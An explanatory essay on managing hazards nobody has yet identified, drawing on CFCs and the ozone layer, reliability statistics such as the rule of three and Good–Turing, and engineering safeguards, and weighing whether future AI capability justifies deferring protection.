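# Managing risks that cannot yet be predicted, and whether future AI capability can justify deferring them

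## Unidentified hazards and the proposal to leave protection for later

An unidentified hazard, often called an "unknown unknown", is a source of possible harm that nobody responsible for a system has yet described. Engineers, regulators and companies have to decide how much protection to require against such hazards before anyone can say what they are. One proposal is to let the activity go ahead and leave part of the protection for later, when people will know more and have better tools. When this proposal is applied to artificial intelligence (AI), the better tools are future AI systems, which would find the hazards and ways to address them.

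Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) carried an unidentified hazard for more than forty years. Nearly all earlier refrigerants were toxic, flammable or both, and in 1926 Thomas Midgley set out to find a nonflammable one. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency in *Refrigerant Safety*, Midgley's team made its first CFC within three days, and the first guinea pig exposed to it was unharmed. The US Bureau of Mines then studied the gas. Sayers (1930), in *Toxicity Of Dichloro-Difluoro Methane*, reported that the developers had given health and explosion hazards "primary attention" and had chosen the compound for commercial use based on laboratory results. That same year, Midgley inhaled the gas at a meeting of the American Chemical Society and blew out a candle with it. Commercial production began in 1931. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would rise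 into the stratosphere and deplete the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. According to Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018), in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*, no one knew of this danger before that warning. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that controls these gases, in 1987, 56 years after production began.

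The early testers checked CFCs for the hazards of earlier refrigerants, and CFCs did well, so it is hard to call the testers careless. More toxicology would not have found the hazard they missed. CFCs are chemically very stable, which makes them useful in refrigerators but also lets them last long enough to carry chlorine up to the ozone layer.

### Hazard, risk and two kinds of uncertainty

A hazard is a source of possible harm, and a risk is a hazard together with how likely and how bad the harm is. Asbestos dust is a hazard that poses a large risk to someone who saws asbestos board every day but a small one to someone who walks past the workshop.

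The economist Frank Knight used the words differently. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) kept "risk" for cases where people know the distribution of outcomes, by calculation or from past statistics, and used "uncertainty" for the rest. Such probabilities come from groups of similar cases, and Knight argued that many situations are too unusual to belong to any group. Knightian uncertainty has since come to mean a situation in which people can list the possible outcomes but cannot give them probabilities. The European Environment Agency's *Conclusions* to a volume of case studies on environmental hazards gives antibiotics in animal feed as an example. From 1969 regulators knew that the possible harm was resistance to those antibiotics in humans, but they did not know how likely it was.

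Knight also remarked that the distinction between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty doesn't affect how a person facing a single decision acts, because that person estimates the odds and acts on the estimate either way. He mentioned in passing "occurrences so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgment.

Those occurrences belong to what the economists John Kay and Mervyn King call radical uncertainty. In the narrow sense, the term means that some of the possible outcomes cannot even be listed, as was clearly the case with CFCs before 1974. *Radical Uncertainty* (Kay and King, 2020) uses it more widely, for any uncertainty that people cannot resolve by looking something up or applying a known probability distribution, including vagueness and ill-defined problems. In a summary of the book written after the pandemic began, King and Kay call COVID-19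 a classic case, although experts had long expected some sort of pandemic and lacked only a probability for this one. Under the narrow definition, COVID-19 looks closer to Knightian uncertainty.

The narrow sense is the one that matters for unidentified hazards, and in *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) apply it to frontier AI, the most capable AI systems of the day. They contrast frontier AI with medicine. A regulator reviewing a new drug may worry about liver damage, but doctors know what liver damage looks like and how much harm it does, so the open question is how often the drug causes it. With frontier AI, they argue, analysts cannot yet list the events whose probabilities they would estimate. They sort possible catastrophes into those nobody has imagined, those that have been imagined but have not happened, and those that have happened. Ozone depletion in general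 passed through all three stages, but the Antarctic ozone hole skipped the second. Scientists had a theory of ozone loss from 1974, but the researchers closest to policy did not anticipate a hole over the South Pole.

That episode also shows that a hazard can be unidentified to the people who need to know about it even when others have the evidence. In 1981, as Andersen and colleagues recount, instruments at Japanese, British and other Antarctic stations recorded a fall in ozone of about 20%. None of the scientists there published the 1981 readings or checked with the other stations, and the alarm came only in 1985. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, a chapter in the same volume of case studies, distinguishes this "institutional ignorance" from "societal ignorance", where nobody has the knowledge. Judge, Elahi and colleagues, in *Beyond the limits of knowledge*, call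 hazards of the institutional kind "unknown knowns" and regard them as an early win for safety, since finding them requires better communication but no new science. Addressing societal ignorance requires research, as well as technologies and institutions that can adapt to surprises.

### Three things that "deferring" can mean

People who say that a problem can wait for better tools may mean any of three policies, which differ greatly in the risks they expose others to.

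Deferring a risk means allowing an activity now and leaving some of the protection against its harms for later. Most of Europe did this with CFC sprays. The United States banned non-essential uses of CFCs in food, drugs and cosmetics in 1978, but European manufacturers kept selling CFC hairspray and deodorant. As late as 1987, such sprays accounted for more than a third of the world's use of ozone-depleting substances, weighted by their effect on ozone.

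The opposite policy is to postpone the activity until protection exists. In the 1970s the United States shelved plans for fleets of supersonic airliners, and Andersen and colleagues attribute the decision partly to warnings that the exhaust would damage the ozone layer.

Postponing preparation means leaving work on a future problem until better tools are available, whether or not anything risky happens in the meantime. This can be a sensible way to schedule research. Suppose a chemist in 1930 had advised against studying where the new refrigerant would end up in the atmosphere, because chemists in 1970 would have much better instruments and could answer the question in a fraction of the time. That might have been good advice about research, but it would not have justified releasing the gas during those forty years. Delaying the research would have lost only some time if the releases had been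 delayed too, but otherwise each year would have added gas that the later chemists could not remove, even with better instruments.

The world was releasing close to a billion pounds of fluorocarbons a year by 1972, when the manufacturer DuPont invited other producers to look into the matter. According to the World Meteorological Organization in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025), an international assessment from 2022 projected that ozone over the Antarctic will return to its 1980 level around 2066 if current policies stay in place. That is about 135 years after the first commercial production of fluorocarbons. NOAA (2026), the US atmospheric agency, reports that recovery was still on track in 2026.

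The same mistake is easy to make with AI. The claim that AI will soon do this research better than we can is a reason to consider who should do the research and when. It justifies running a hazardous activity today only if several further claims are also true.

### The argument for deferral

In discussions of hazards from AI itself, alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work.

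Written out in full, the case for deferring a risk on the strength of future AI has five premises:

1. Nobody can specify the hazard now, so any protection built today would be partly guesswork.
2. Future AI will be far more capable than today's, and may reach superintelligence.
3. That capability will yield protection: AI will identify the hazard, devise a remedy and help people put it into practice.
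4. The protection will arrive before the hazard does serious harm.
5. Waiting costs less than acting now.

If all five hold, the activity may go ahead and the protection may follow.

The history of CFCs partly supports this argument. An official who demanded protection against an unidentified hazard in 1930 would have struggled to say what that protection should be. Later science found the hazard, chemists and engineers produced substitutes, and by 2017 the world had phased out 99% of the ozone-depleting substances that the treaty controls. Holding back CFCs until every question about them was settled would have left households with gases that could poison them or catch fire. But protection came late (premise 4), and missing knowledge caused only part of the delay. Thirteen years passed between the warning and the treaty, and during that time CFC manufacturers bought full-page newspaper advertisements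 that questioned the findings. Premise 3 therefore has to cover adoption as well as invention, because a remedy does not protect anyone until people adopt it.

Each premise needs its own support. Evidence of rapid AI progress is mainly relevant to premise 2, and a person can accept it fully while doubting premises 3 and 4. Doubts also compound, so someone who gives premises 2, 3 and 4 an 80% chance each, assuming in each case that the earlier ones hold, should give all three together a chance of about 51%. That may be enough if failure would do little harm and delay would do a lot, but it is far too low if failure would be permanent, so the argument depends heavily on how premise 5 compares these harms.

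Premise 1 is weaker than it looks because some hazards are unknown to the people in charge but known to someone else ("unknown knowns"). The European Environment Agency finds this institutional ignorance in most of its case studies. In such cases, the people in charge can often learn of the hazard by asking, without waiting for a more capable AI.

Premises 1 and 4 are also in tension. Someone who cannot say what a hazard is will usually have trouble saying when it will cause harm, and so has little basis for predicting that protection will be ready in time. Defenders of deferral can reply that people can sometimes limit harm without identifying the hazard, for instance when an activity is small, leaves nothing behind and can stop within a day. If AI is also improving fast, the period of exposure is short. This seems right for some activities, but not for the release of a gas that stays in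 the atmosphere for decades.

When the hazard is a powerful AI system, the growth in capability described in premise 2 may bring the danger as well as the expected protection. AI can supply the protection described in premise 3 only if the systems doing the work are aligned well enough to be trusted with it.

### The argument against it

Opponents of deferral agree that nobody can specify the hazard, but they argue that it may therefore be large, fast or irreversible. If the harm is irreversible, protection that arrives afterwards is useless against it. People can limit the scale of an activity, keep the ability to stop it, and watch for early signs of trouble without knowing what the hazard is. Opponents conclude that at least these measures should be in place before the activity grows too large for anyone to undo.

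CFCs also give this argument some support. The European Environment Agency points out that the gases were artificial, new and persistent, and that they would spread through the whole environment. Even without knowing about ozone, people could have worked out that any problem would take many years to go away. The agency also describes a habit of mind similar to premise 4, the assumption that any serious problem will show itself in time for people to correct it. With bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease"), British officials kept citing the absence of evidence of harm while nobody was collecting the evidence. Veterinarians identified the disease in 1986, but research to check the official position that cows did not pass it to their calves began only in 1989. That research eventually showed that they did. Better tools in the future are of little use against a hazard if nobody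 is looking for it in the meantime.

The opposing argument is weak because it would apply to so many substances. Every new substance is novel, and many useful ones persist. Most of the agency's case studies involved serious harm, so they cannot show how often a novel and persistent substance turns out to be harmless. The agency acknowledges in its *Conclusions* that too much precaution can mean lost innovation and lost lines of scientific inquiry. A strict rule against stable gases in 1930 would have excluded CFCs for their stability, which was one of the properties that made them useful.

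Opponents could ask for a less strict rule, though. In 1974, cosmetic and convenience sprays, mainly deodorant and hairspray, accounted for about half of the world's emissions of ozone-depleting substances, again weighted by their effect on ozone. The American ban of 1978 applied to these sprays but not to refrigerators.

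## Estimating the chance of a hazard nobody has identified

The amount of protection to demand against an unidentified hazard depends partly on how likely the hazard is. Nobody in 1930 could have given a probability for ozone depletion, because nobody had thought of it. But engineers can count past failures without knowing what will cause the next one, and they can check how often new kinds of failure still appear and how often careful safety arguments turn out to be wrong. These methods produce usable estimates, though they depend on assumptions that are easy to forget.

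### The rule of three

Suppose a system has run n times without failing. If it fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n clean runs, an engineer can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 3/n. For 300 clean runs, the bound is 1%.

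The 95% means that if the true probability were above 3/n, a clean record of that length would occur less than 5% of the time. The bound is not a best guess, and the true probability may be far lower.

The rule applies to hours as well as runs. Showing that a machine fails less than once per billion hours takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years for a single machine. By the same arithmetic, a drug trial with 3,000 patients can easily miss a side effect that affects one patient in 5,000.

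This rule is attractive for unidentified hazards because people can count a failure without knowing its cause, but they do have to notice it. If a manufacturer had applied the rule to millions of CFC refrigerators in 1970, it would have found a very low upper bound on the chance of poisoning or fire. The result would have had no bearing on ozone depletion, because nobody was counting that as a failure. The refrigerators also weren't independent trials of ozone depletion, since they all added to the same damage.

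### The Good–Turing estimate

A record that contains some failures can also show how complete a list of hazards is. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and the mathematician Alan Turing, uses the number of kinds of event that have occurred exactly once:

chance that the next event is of an unseen kind ≈ (number of kinds seen once) / (number of events)

Suppose a chemical plant has logged 1,000 incidents and sorted them by cause, and 12 of the causes appear exactly once. The chance that the next incident has a cause not yet in the log is then about 12/1,000, or 1.2%.

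This works because, if a randomly chosen incident from the 1,000 had happened last, its cause would have been new only if it appeared nowhere else in the log. That is true of 12 of the 1,000 incidents. If the order of the incidents doesn't matter, the next incident has about the same chance of having a new cause.

The method assumes that incidents come independently from a fixed mix of causes, so it becomes unreliable when a plant ages or changes its process. The estimate also depends on how finely incidents are sorted. If a manager filed both a corroded valve and a forklift collision with a pipe under "leak", the estimate would fall because there would be fewer one-off causes, but the plant would be no safer. The 1.2% also covers surprises of every size, from a blocked drain to an explosion.

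The estimate is a useful check on a hazard list. If a plant has had ten incidents with ten different causes, the formula gives a 100% chance that the next incident will have a new cause. That figure shouldn't be taken literally, but it suggests that the list is still missing most of the plant's hazards.

### The limits of testing

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why the target failure rate for a critical electronic system in aviation is as low as one per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a 10% chance of at least one failure of that system, and each aircraft may carry many critical systems.

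It is hard to show that a system meets the requirement. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center considered a system that should have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for a first failure to 114 years, but budgets for such expensive systems rarely allow more than ten copies.

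Engineers can fix each fault as it appears and project the improvement forward, but the returns diminish. In Littlewood and Strigini's analysis of failure data from a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and those that remain rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Fixes can also introduce new faults, and ruling this out by testing requires another long run of the program.

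Butler and Finelli reached a similar result with another program. It failed on 98% of inputs after programmers had removed one bug, and on less than 0.1% after they had removed six. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output, so that the system fails only if at least two versions are wrong on the same input. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But the independence assumption is doubtful. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than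 independence would predict.

A long test may not expose this problem in a more reliable system. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. Engineers who tested them for 100 years would most likely see no joint failure. If they then assumed the versions failed independently, they would estimate a joint failure rate about 300 times too low.

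One exception is a system that receives only one input a day. If testers can check ten inputs a second, they need about 1.3 years to show that it meets the same requirement. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, also argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard instead. But Ashmore doesn't expect quantification to be practical in every case.

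These results from 1993 are mostly arithmetic, so better testing tools don't overturn them. Mathematical proof gets around them, since a proof that a program meets its specification covers every input. It helps less with unidentified hazards, because a hazard nobody has thought of is probably missing from the specification.

### Correcting for a flawed safety argument

When testing can't support a claim of safety, people usually rely on a theory, a model and a calculation that together imply disaster is very unlikely. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, a talk to fellow specialists, Strigini (2025) said that expensive analyses made to get permission to operate a system are "so often wrong".

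Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, propose a correction for this. They point out that an expert's estimate is really the probability of a catastrophe if the expert's argument is sound. Let X stand for the catastrophe, A for the argument being sound, and the vertical bar for "given that". The probability that people want to know is then:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

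Suppose experts estimate the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Their argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and thinks that even then the catastrophe would have only a one in 1,000 chance of happening. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes 0.999 × one in a billion to the total risk. The possibility that it is wrong contributes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the experts' estimate. If the experts refined their calculation and lowered their estimate to one in a trillion, the total would hardly change.

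A one in 1,000 chance that the report is wrong is, if anything, too low an estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many papers with serious errors are never retracted. Physics may have a lower error rate than medicine, but it has also had some large errors. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons because their model neglected lithium-7's contribution, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

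The safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State, matches the example more closely. Some people worried that the collider might produce "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more strange matter. An influential analysis put the chance below two in a billion per year of operation. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed.

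After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in the argument that it was safe. The argument counted the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, but people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so they would see a surviving Earth even if disasters that destroy planets were common. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for the flaw, they found that the risk was below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original estimate. The case is good evidence that safety arguments can have unnoticed flaws, but much weaker evidence that a flaw means danger.

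The formula requires both numbers, and P(X | not A) is the harder one to estimate. Ord and colleagues concede that people have very little idea what it should be for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the successor that raised similar fears. A critic who chooses this number freely can get nearly any answer. If the reader in the example above lowered it from one in 1,000 to one in a million, the total would drop to about two in a billion, and almost all of the correction would disappear.

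I think the better use of the formula is to work out what defenders of an activity would have to show.

Ord and colleagues apply this reasoning to the LHC. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, and there is a one in 10,000 chance that its safety argument is flawed. Since a disaster would kill everyone, the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed, P(X | not A), would have to be below 0.15%, and someone would need to give a reason to believe that it is.

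A second, independent argument helps much more than a more precise version of the first. One analysis of whether the LHC could create dangerous black holes contains three arguments. The black holes should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep their electric charge, and those made by cosmic rays would already have revealed any danger. If they were both stable and neutral, the survival of old, dense stars shows that they would grow too slowly to be dangerous. Each argument covers some of the cases in which the previous one fails. But arguments can share mistakes, as the 27 programs did, and physicists who rely on the same background theory may all be wrong for the same reason.

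The correction matters most when the claimed risk is tiny. It might move an estimate of 10% to 10.001%, a negligible change. But *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which considers how courts should handle dangerous experiments, quotes the physicist Michelangelo Mangano speaking of probabilities below 10^-40. No human argument is reliable enough to justify taking such a number at face value.

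One objection to this reasoning is that it would prohibit everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two possibilities cancel out. This reply works for pencils, but it is less clear what to do about a new technology when people can imagine a mechanism for disaster but cannot say much about it.

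### Accidents that companies did not foresee

European law requires chemical plants and other sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances, known as Seveso sites, to identify their major accident risks, so the hazards they list can be compared with the accidents they have. In *Reducing Unknown Risk*, Lindhout, Kingston-Howlett and colleagues (2020) report a "significant gap" between the accident scenarios that companies foresee and those that occur. They suspect that this gap is a large part of why major accidents are no longer becoming rarer in the Netherlands and Belgium. The threat there has been nearly constant for 35 years, according to Lindhout's *Unknown Risk* (2019).

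Lindhout and colleagues don't give the share of accidents that companies failed to foresee. The figures they do give concern types of risk, and come from Lindhout and Reniers (2017), in *Risk validation by the regulator in Seveso companies*. Lindhout had inspected Dutch Seveso sites for 13 years and wrote an account of the experience, from which the two researchers drew a list of 44 types of risk. The 2020 paper sorts them by how much people know about them:

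| What people know | Types of risk |
|---|---|
| Enough to act (including one risk already under control) | 9 |
| Something, but the risk needs investigation | 18 |
| Little beyond the conditions in which it might appear | 9 |
| Only that such a risk may exist | 7 |
| Nothing, and nobody could | 1 |

Only one of the 44 types is completely beyond anyone's knowledge. Many of the others are mundane, such as a known danger still waiting on an action list, or staff who no longer understand an old plant. The share of accidents that are unforeseeable could be higher or lower than one in 44, because a single type could account for many accidents or none. The types also reflect one inspector's experience.

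The European Commission's Joint Research Centre quotes a 1921 statement blaming a chemical disaster on "unknown natural factors", and responds that such factors are rarely an underlying cause of chemical accidents today. *Ageing assets at major hazard chemical sites* describes 83 major Dutch accidents caused by material degradation, a quarter of all those in the database. Everyone in the industry knows that materials degrade, but the operators still had difficulty foreseeing the consequences.

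So most of the gap seems to be what the previous section called "unknown knowns", and companies could close much of it with existing knowledge. Regulators could measure the gap by checking, after each major accident, whether the company's safety report had included that scenario, and they could publish the running total.

### When the next system is different

All of these methods use past cases to estimate the next one, so their accuracy depends on how closely the past cases resemble it. Littlewood and Strigini warn that test results predict a program's reliability only if the test inputs are representative of real use. The same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. The same problem affects Good–Turing when the mix of causes changes, and an error rate from biomedical papers when it is applied to particle physics. It also arises with a new AI model, because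 its predecessors' record may not carry over.

The formula from Ord and colleagues shows how much this matters if A now stands for "the new system is like the old one". Suppose the old system had 3,000 clean runs, which puts its failure probability below 0.1%. Engineers then redesign it and think there is a 10% chance that they have changed something important, in which case it would fail on 5% of runs. The failure probability of the new system could then be as high as 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or about 0.6%, which is six times the old bound. Most of that comes from the redesign, so even another million clean runs of the old system would only lower the figure to about 0.5%.

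These numbers are rough, but decision-makers often have nothing better. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the risks of AI with the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, argues that imprecise and contested probabilities are normal in risk management. People have to use them when they cannot avoid a choice, because doing nothing also carries risks.

The methods are particularly good for exposing claims that go beyond the evidence. If a company has 10,000 failure-free hours, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about one per 3,300 hours. If the company believes its system is a thousand times safer than that, it needs another argument to show it, and people can then ask how likely that argument is to be wrong.

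A clean record can also help an operator judge whether it is safe to wait for better protection. Suppose a system has run for n years without a failure, and its operator initially treated every yearly failure probability as equally likely. A formula dating back to Pierre-Simon Laplace then gives the chance of another m clean years as (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After ten clean years, the chance of one more is about 92%, but the chance of ten more is only about 52%. An operator who expects protection next year therefore faces a much lower chance of failure before it arrives than one who expects it in a decade. Both calculations assume that failures become apparent promptly. The harm from CFCs did not, so the first forty years without any sign of ozone loss were poor evidence that the gases were safe.

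## Designing systems to survive failures nobody foresaw

A refrigerator maker in 1930 could not have designed against ozone depletion, but building refrigerators that leaked less gas would have reduced whatever harm the gas turned out to cause. Engineers have several general measures like this. Each works against many hazards, including some nobody has identified, but depends on an assumption that an unidentified hazard can break.

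### Margins, containment and safe states

A safety margin is strength beyond what the expected load requires. If a bridge has to carry 20 tonnes and the engineer builds it for 40, it should survive an overloaded lorry, a weak batch of steel or an arithmetic mistake, and the engineer doesn't need to know which of these will happen.

A safety margin helps less when a hazard acts in a way the margin wasn't designed for. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, the rules of the time required a cabin to withstand twice its normal pressure, and de Havilland designed the Comet, the first jet airliner, to withstand two and a half times. Two Comets nevertheless broke up in flight in 1954, after about 1,300 and 900 flights. The extra strength was meant to protect against a single very high load, but the metal failed from fatigue, the gradual cracking caused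 by many ordinary loads.

Containment is a barrier that keeps harm within a limited space. The thick building around a reactor does the same job whether a pipe bursts or an operator makes a mistake. When part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the building held in most of the radioactive material. The barrier can fail if the pressure exceeds what its designers allowed for. This happened in 2011 at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, where hydrogen leaked out of the containments and exploded. Containment also cannot help when using a product means releasing it, as with CFC hairspray.

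It is therefore worth studying what would happen if containment failed. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) describes how the United States moved away from such studies. A 1957 study examined the consequences of a major reactor accident, but a 1975 study put the probability of one so low that regulators stopped looking at the consequences, and evacuation plans came to assume small leaks. Such a probability leaves out hazards that nobody has identified. Studies like the 1957 one are more useful for those hazards, because people can estimate what a release would do to a nearby city without knowing what would cause it.

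Shutting down to a safe state also protects against failures with many different causes. When a signal fails, a train can stop before anyone knows why. But an aircraft can't stop at 35,000 feet, and for some systems stopping isn't enough. A nuclear reactor still produces about 6% of its full-power heat just after shutdown. The reactors running at Fukushima shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, as designed, but three of them melted down because they then lost their cooling.

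### Redundancy and common causes

Redundancy means having more than one component that can do the same job. Suppose a plant has two sensors, either of which can trigger a shutdown, and each fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million demands (1,000 × 1,000).

This multiplication also gets around some of the limits of testing. By the rule of three, engineers need about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that one sensor fails less than once in 1,000 demands, but about 3 million to show directly that a system fails less than once in a million. Downer explains that regulators of aircraft and reactors rely on this multiplication to calculate failure rates that no test could demonstrate.

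The weak point is common-cause failure, in which one event or shared flaw defeats several layers of protection at once. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, present the most widely used correction, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Let p be the chance that one channel fails, and let β (beta) be the share of its failures that come from a common cause. For two channels, the chance of a joint failure on a given demand is then roughly:

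P(both fail) ≈ [(1 − β)p]² + βp

With p at one in 1,000 and β at 5%, the first term is about 0.9 in a million and the second is 50 in a million. The total is about 51 in a million, roughly 50 times the rate for independent sensors.

Adding a third sensor barely helps, because the model assumes that a common cause disables every sensor. The joint failure rate stays at about 50 in a million, whereas it would fall to one in a billion if the failures were independent. Reducing β, the share of failures that have a common cause, from 5% to 1% would lower the rate for two sensors to about 11 in a million. An engineer with money for one improvement would therefore usually do better to make the two sensors less alike than to add a third.

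Sensors can share a design, software, a location or a maintenance crew. Rausand and Lundteigen recommend separating them, using different types and keeping the system simple enough for people to spot hidden connections. To choose a value for β, engineers can use a checklist of 37 questions in IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems. The checklist gives values between 1% and 10% for sensors, which puts the joint failure rate in this example between 11 and about 100 in a million. Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that the scores seem "a bit arbitrary". The checklist also covers only the connections its writers thought of, and an unidentified hazard may act through one they missed.

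Japan Airlines Flight 123, a Boeing 747, had four hydraulic lines for its controls. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737-200*, a badly repaired bulkhead burst in 1985 and the damage severed all four lines. Only four of the 524 people on board survived. At Fukushima, as Downer notes, safety assessments wrongly assumed that the backup generators would fail independently, and the tsunami flooded most of them. An airliner's engines are not fully independent either, since a flock of birds can hit more than one.

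Defence in depth uses several layers of protection, arranged so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. A chemical tank might have an alarm, a relief valve and a wall around it to catch spills. Layers that work in different ways usually share fewer weaknesses than copies of one device, but cutting the maintenance budget can weaken both the alarm and the valve. AI systems that check one another's research may also share weaknesses. Confidence in one layer can also lead people to neglect another, which contributed to one of the accidents described below.

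### Responding to symptoms

Lochbaum (2016) explains in *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants* that, before Three Mile Island, workers had to diagnose the cause of an accident and then follow the procedure for it. Even when they got the cause right, the procedure gave little help if the equipment it called for was broken.

After the accident, the industry wrote procedures that start from symptoms. If the water level in the reactor falls, operators add water by whatever means they have and look for the leak afterwards. Such a procedure can work for an accident nobody has described, as long as the accident shows up on an instrument that operators watch.

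Wood-Leaver and Associates' *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, a report written for US regulators, identifies the main difficulty, which is that very different accidents can look alike to operators who watch only a few symptoms, even though they call for different responses. At Three Mile Island, water was escaping through a valve that had stuck open, but a high level in one connected tank misled the operators into concluding that the system had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply.

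Symptoms also need a response attached to them, and the fall in Antarctic ozone in 1981 had none.

After Fukushima, US regulators applied similar reasoning to equipment. In March 2012, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered reactor operators to prepare for natural disasters more severe than their plants were designed to withstand. Operators had to assume that every reactor at a site had lost alternating-current power and normal access to cooling water at the same time, and still be able to cool the reactor cores and spent fuel and preserve containment. They did not have to specify what had caused the losses, such as an earthquake or a flood.

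The response has three phases. For the first hours, the plant relies on installed equipment such as batteries and steam-driven pumps. Workers then use hoses and cables to connect portable pumps and generators, which the site stores where a disaster should not destroy all of them. Finally, heavier equipment arrives from one of two national depots, in Memphis and Phoenix.

Portable equipment protects against more than a repeat of the Japanese tsunami. A higher sea wall would have helped only with floods, whereas a portable pump can replace one disabled by flooding, fire or mechanical failure. But the connection points must survive, and workers must reach them before the batteries run out. At Fukushima, workers had just laid a temporary power cable when the first hydrogen explosion damaged it. Portable equipment also offers less protection if an accident develops faster than the crew can respond,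 or if the danger comes from something other than lost power and cooling.

### Searching for unknown hazardous scenarios

A car can be dangerous even when nothing in it is broken. Suppose its camera mistakes a low yellow moon for an amber traffic light and the car brakes hard on a motorway. The camera and the brakes both worked as designed, so a spare camera of the same type would make the same mistake.

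ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, deals with hazards of this kind. ISO (2022) defines "safety of the intended functionality" as the absence of unreasonable risk from two sorts of shortcoming. Either the specification left something out, or the system doesn't perform well enough for the situations it meets. Engineers sort driving scenarios into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
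|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The moon starts in area 3. Engineers look for such cases by analysing the design, running simulations and driving in the environment where customers will use the car. BSI's *Driving safety forward* describes the validation phase as covering enough of that environment to discover unknown "triggering conditions", such as the moon. Once a tester has found the problem, the scenario moves to area 2. The engineers might then make the car check apparent traffic lights against a map, and if further tests show that this works, the scenario moves to area 1. The team repeats the process until the chance of meeting further unknown and unsafe scenarios is "sufficiently low", the goal given in ASAM's *Automotive Industry Insights*.

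Area 3 therefore shrinks but never has to reach zero, and testing brings diminishing returns, as debugging does. By the rule of three, it takes about 300 million crash-free kilometres to show that unknown scenarios cause fewer than one serious crash per 100 million kilometres, and the count may have to restart after a major software update. Area 3 can also grow after the car goes on sale, for example when a city fills with a new type of scooter, so the standard covers the period of use as well as development.

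Unlike the other measures, this approach identifies unknown hazards. It doesn't protect against the ones it misses, so a car still needs general safeguards such as low speeds, seat belts and a way to hand over control or stop.

### False beliefs that seemed reasonable

The sociologist John Downer argues that even very careful engineers will fail to prevent some accidents. In *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010), he calls these "epistemic accidents", which occur because an engineering assumption is false, although people had good reasons to believe it.

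His argument starts from the fact that no test can reproduce the world completely. Engineers have to use their existing theories to choose which conditions matter. If a theory is wrong, the test may leave out the very condition that would expose the error. The system then passes, and everyone becomes more confident. No procedure can reliably identify the false beliefs in advance, so engineers will discover some of them only when something fails.

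Downer contrasts this with what another sociologist, Charles Perrow, calls "normal accidents", in which several small, familiar faults combine in a way nobody expected. Perrow thinks such accidents are inevitable in systems where parts interact in complex ways and people have little time to intervene. The exact combination will probably never recur, and engineers learn little from the individual faults because they are already familiar. An epistemic accident is likely to recur, because every aircraft of the same design depends on the same false belief. Epistemic accidents are also more likely when a design is new.

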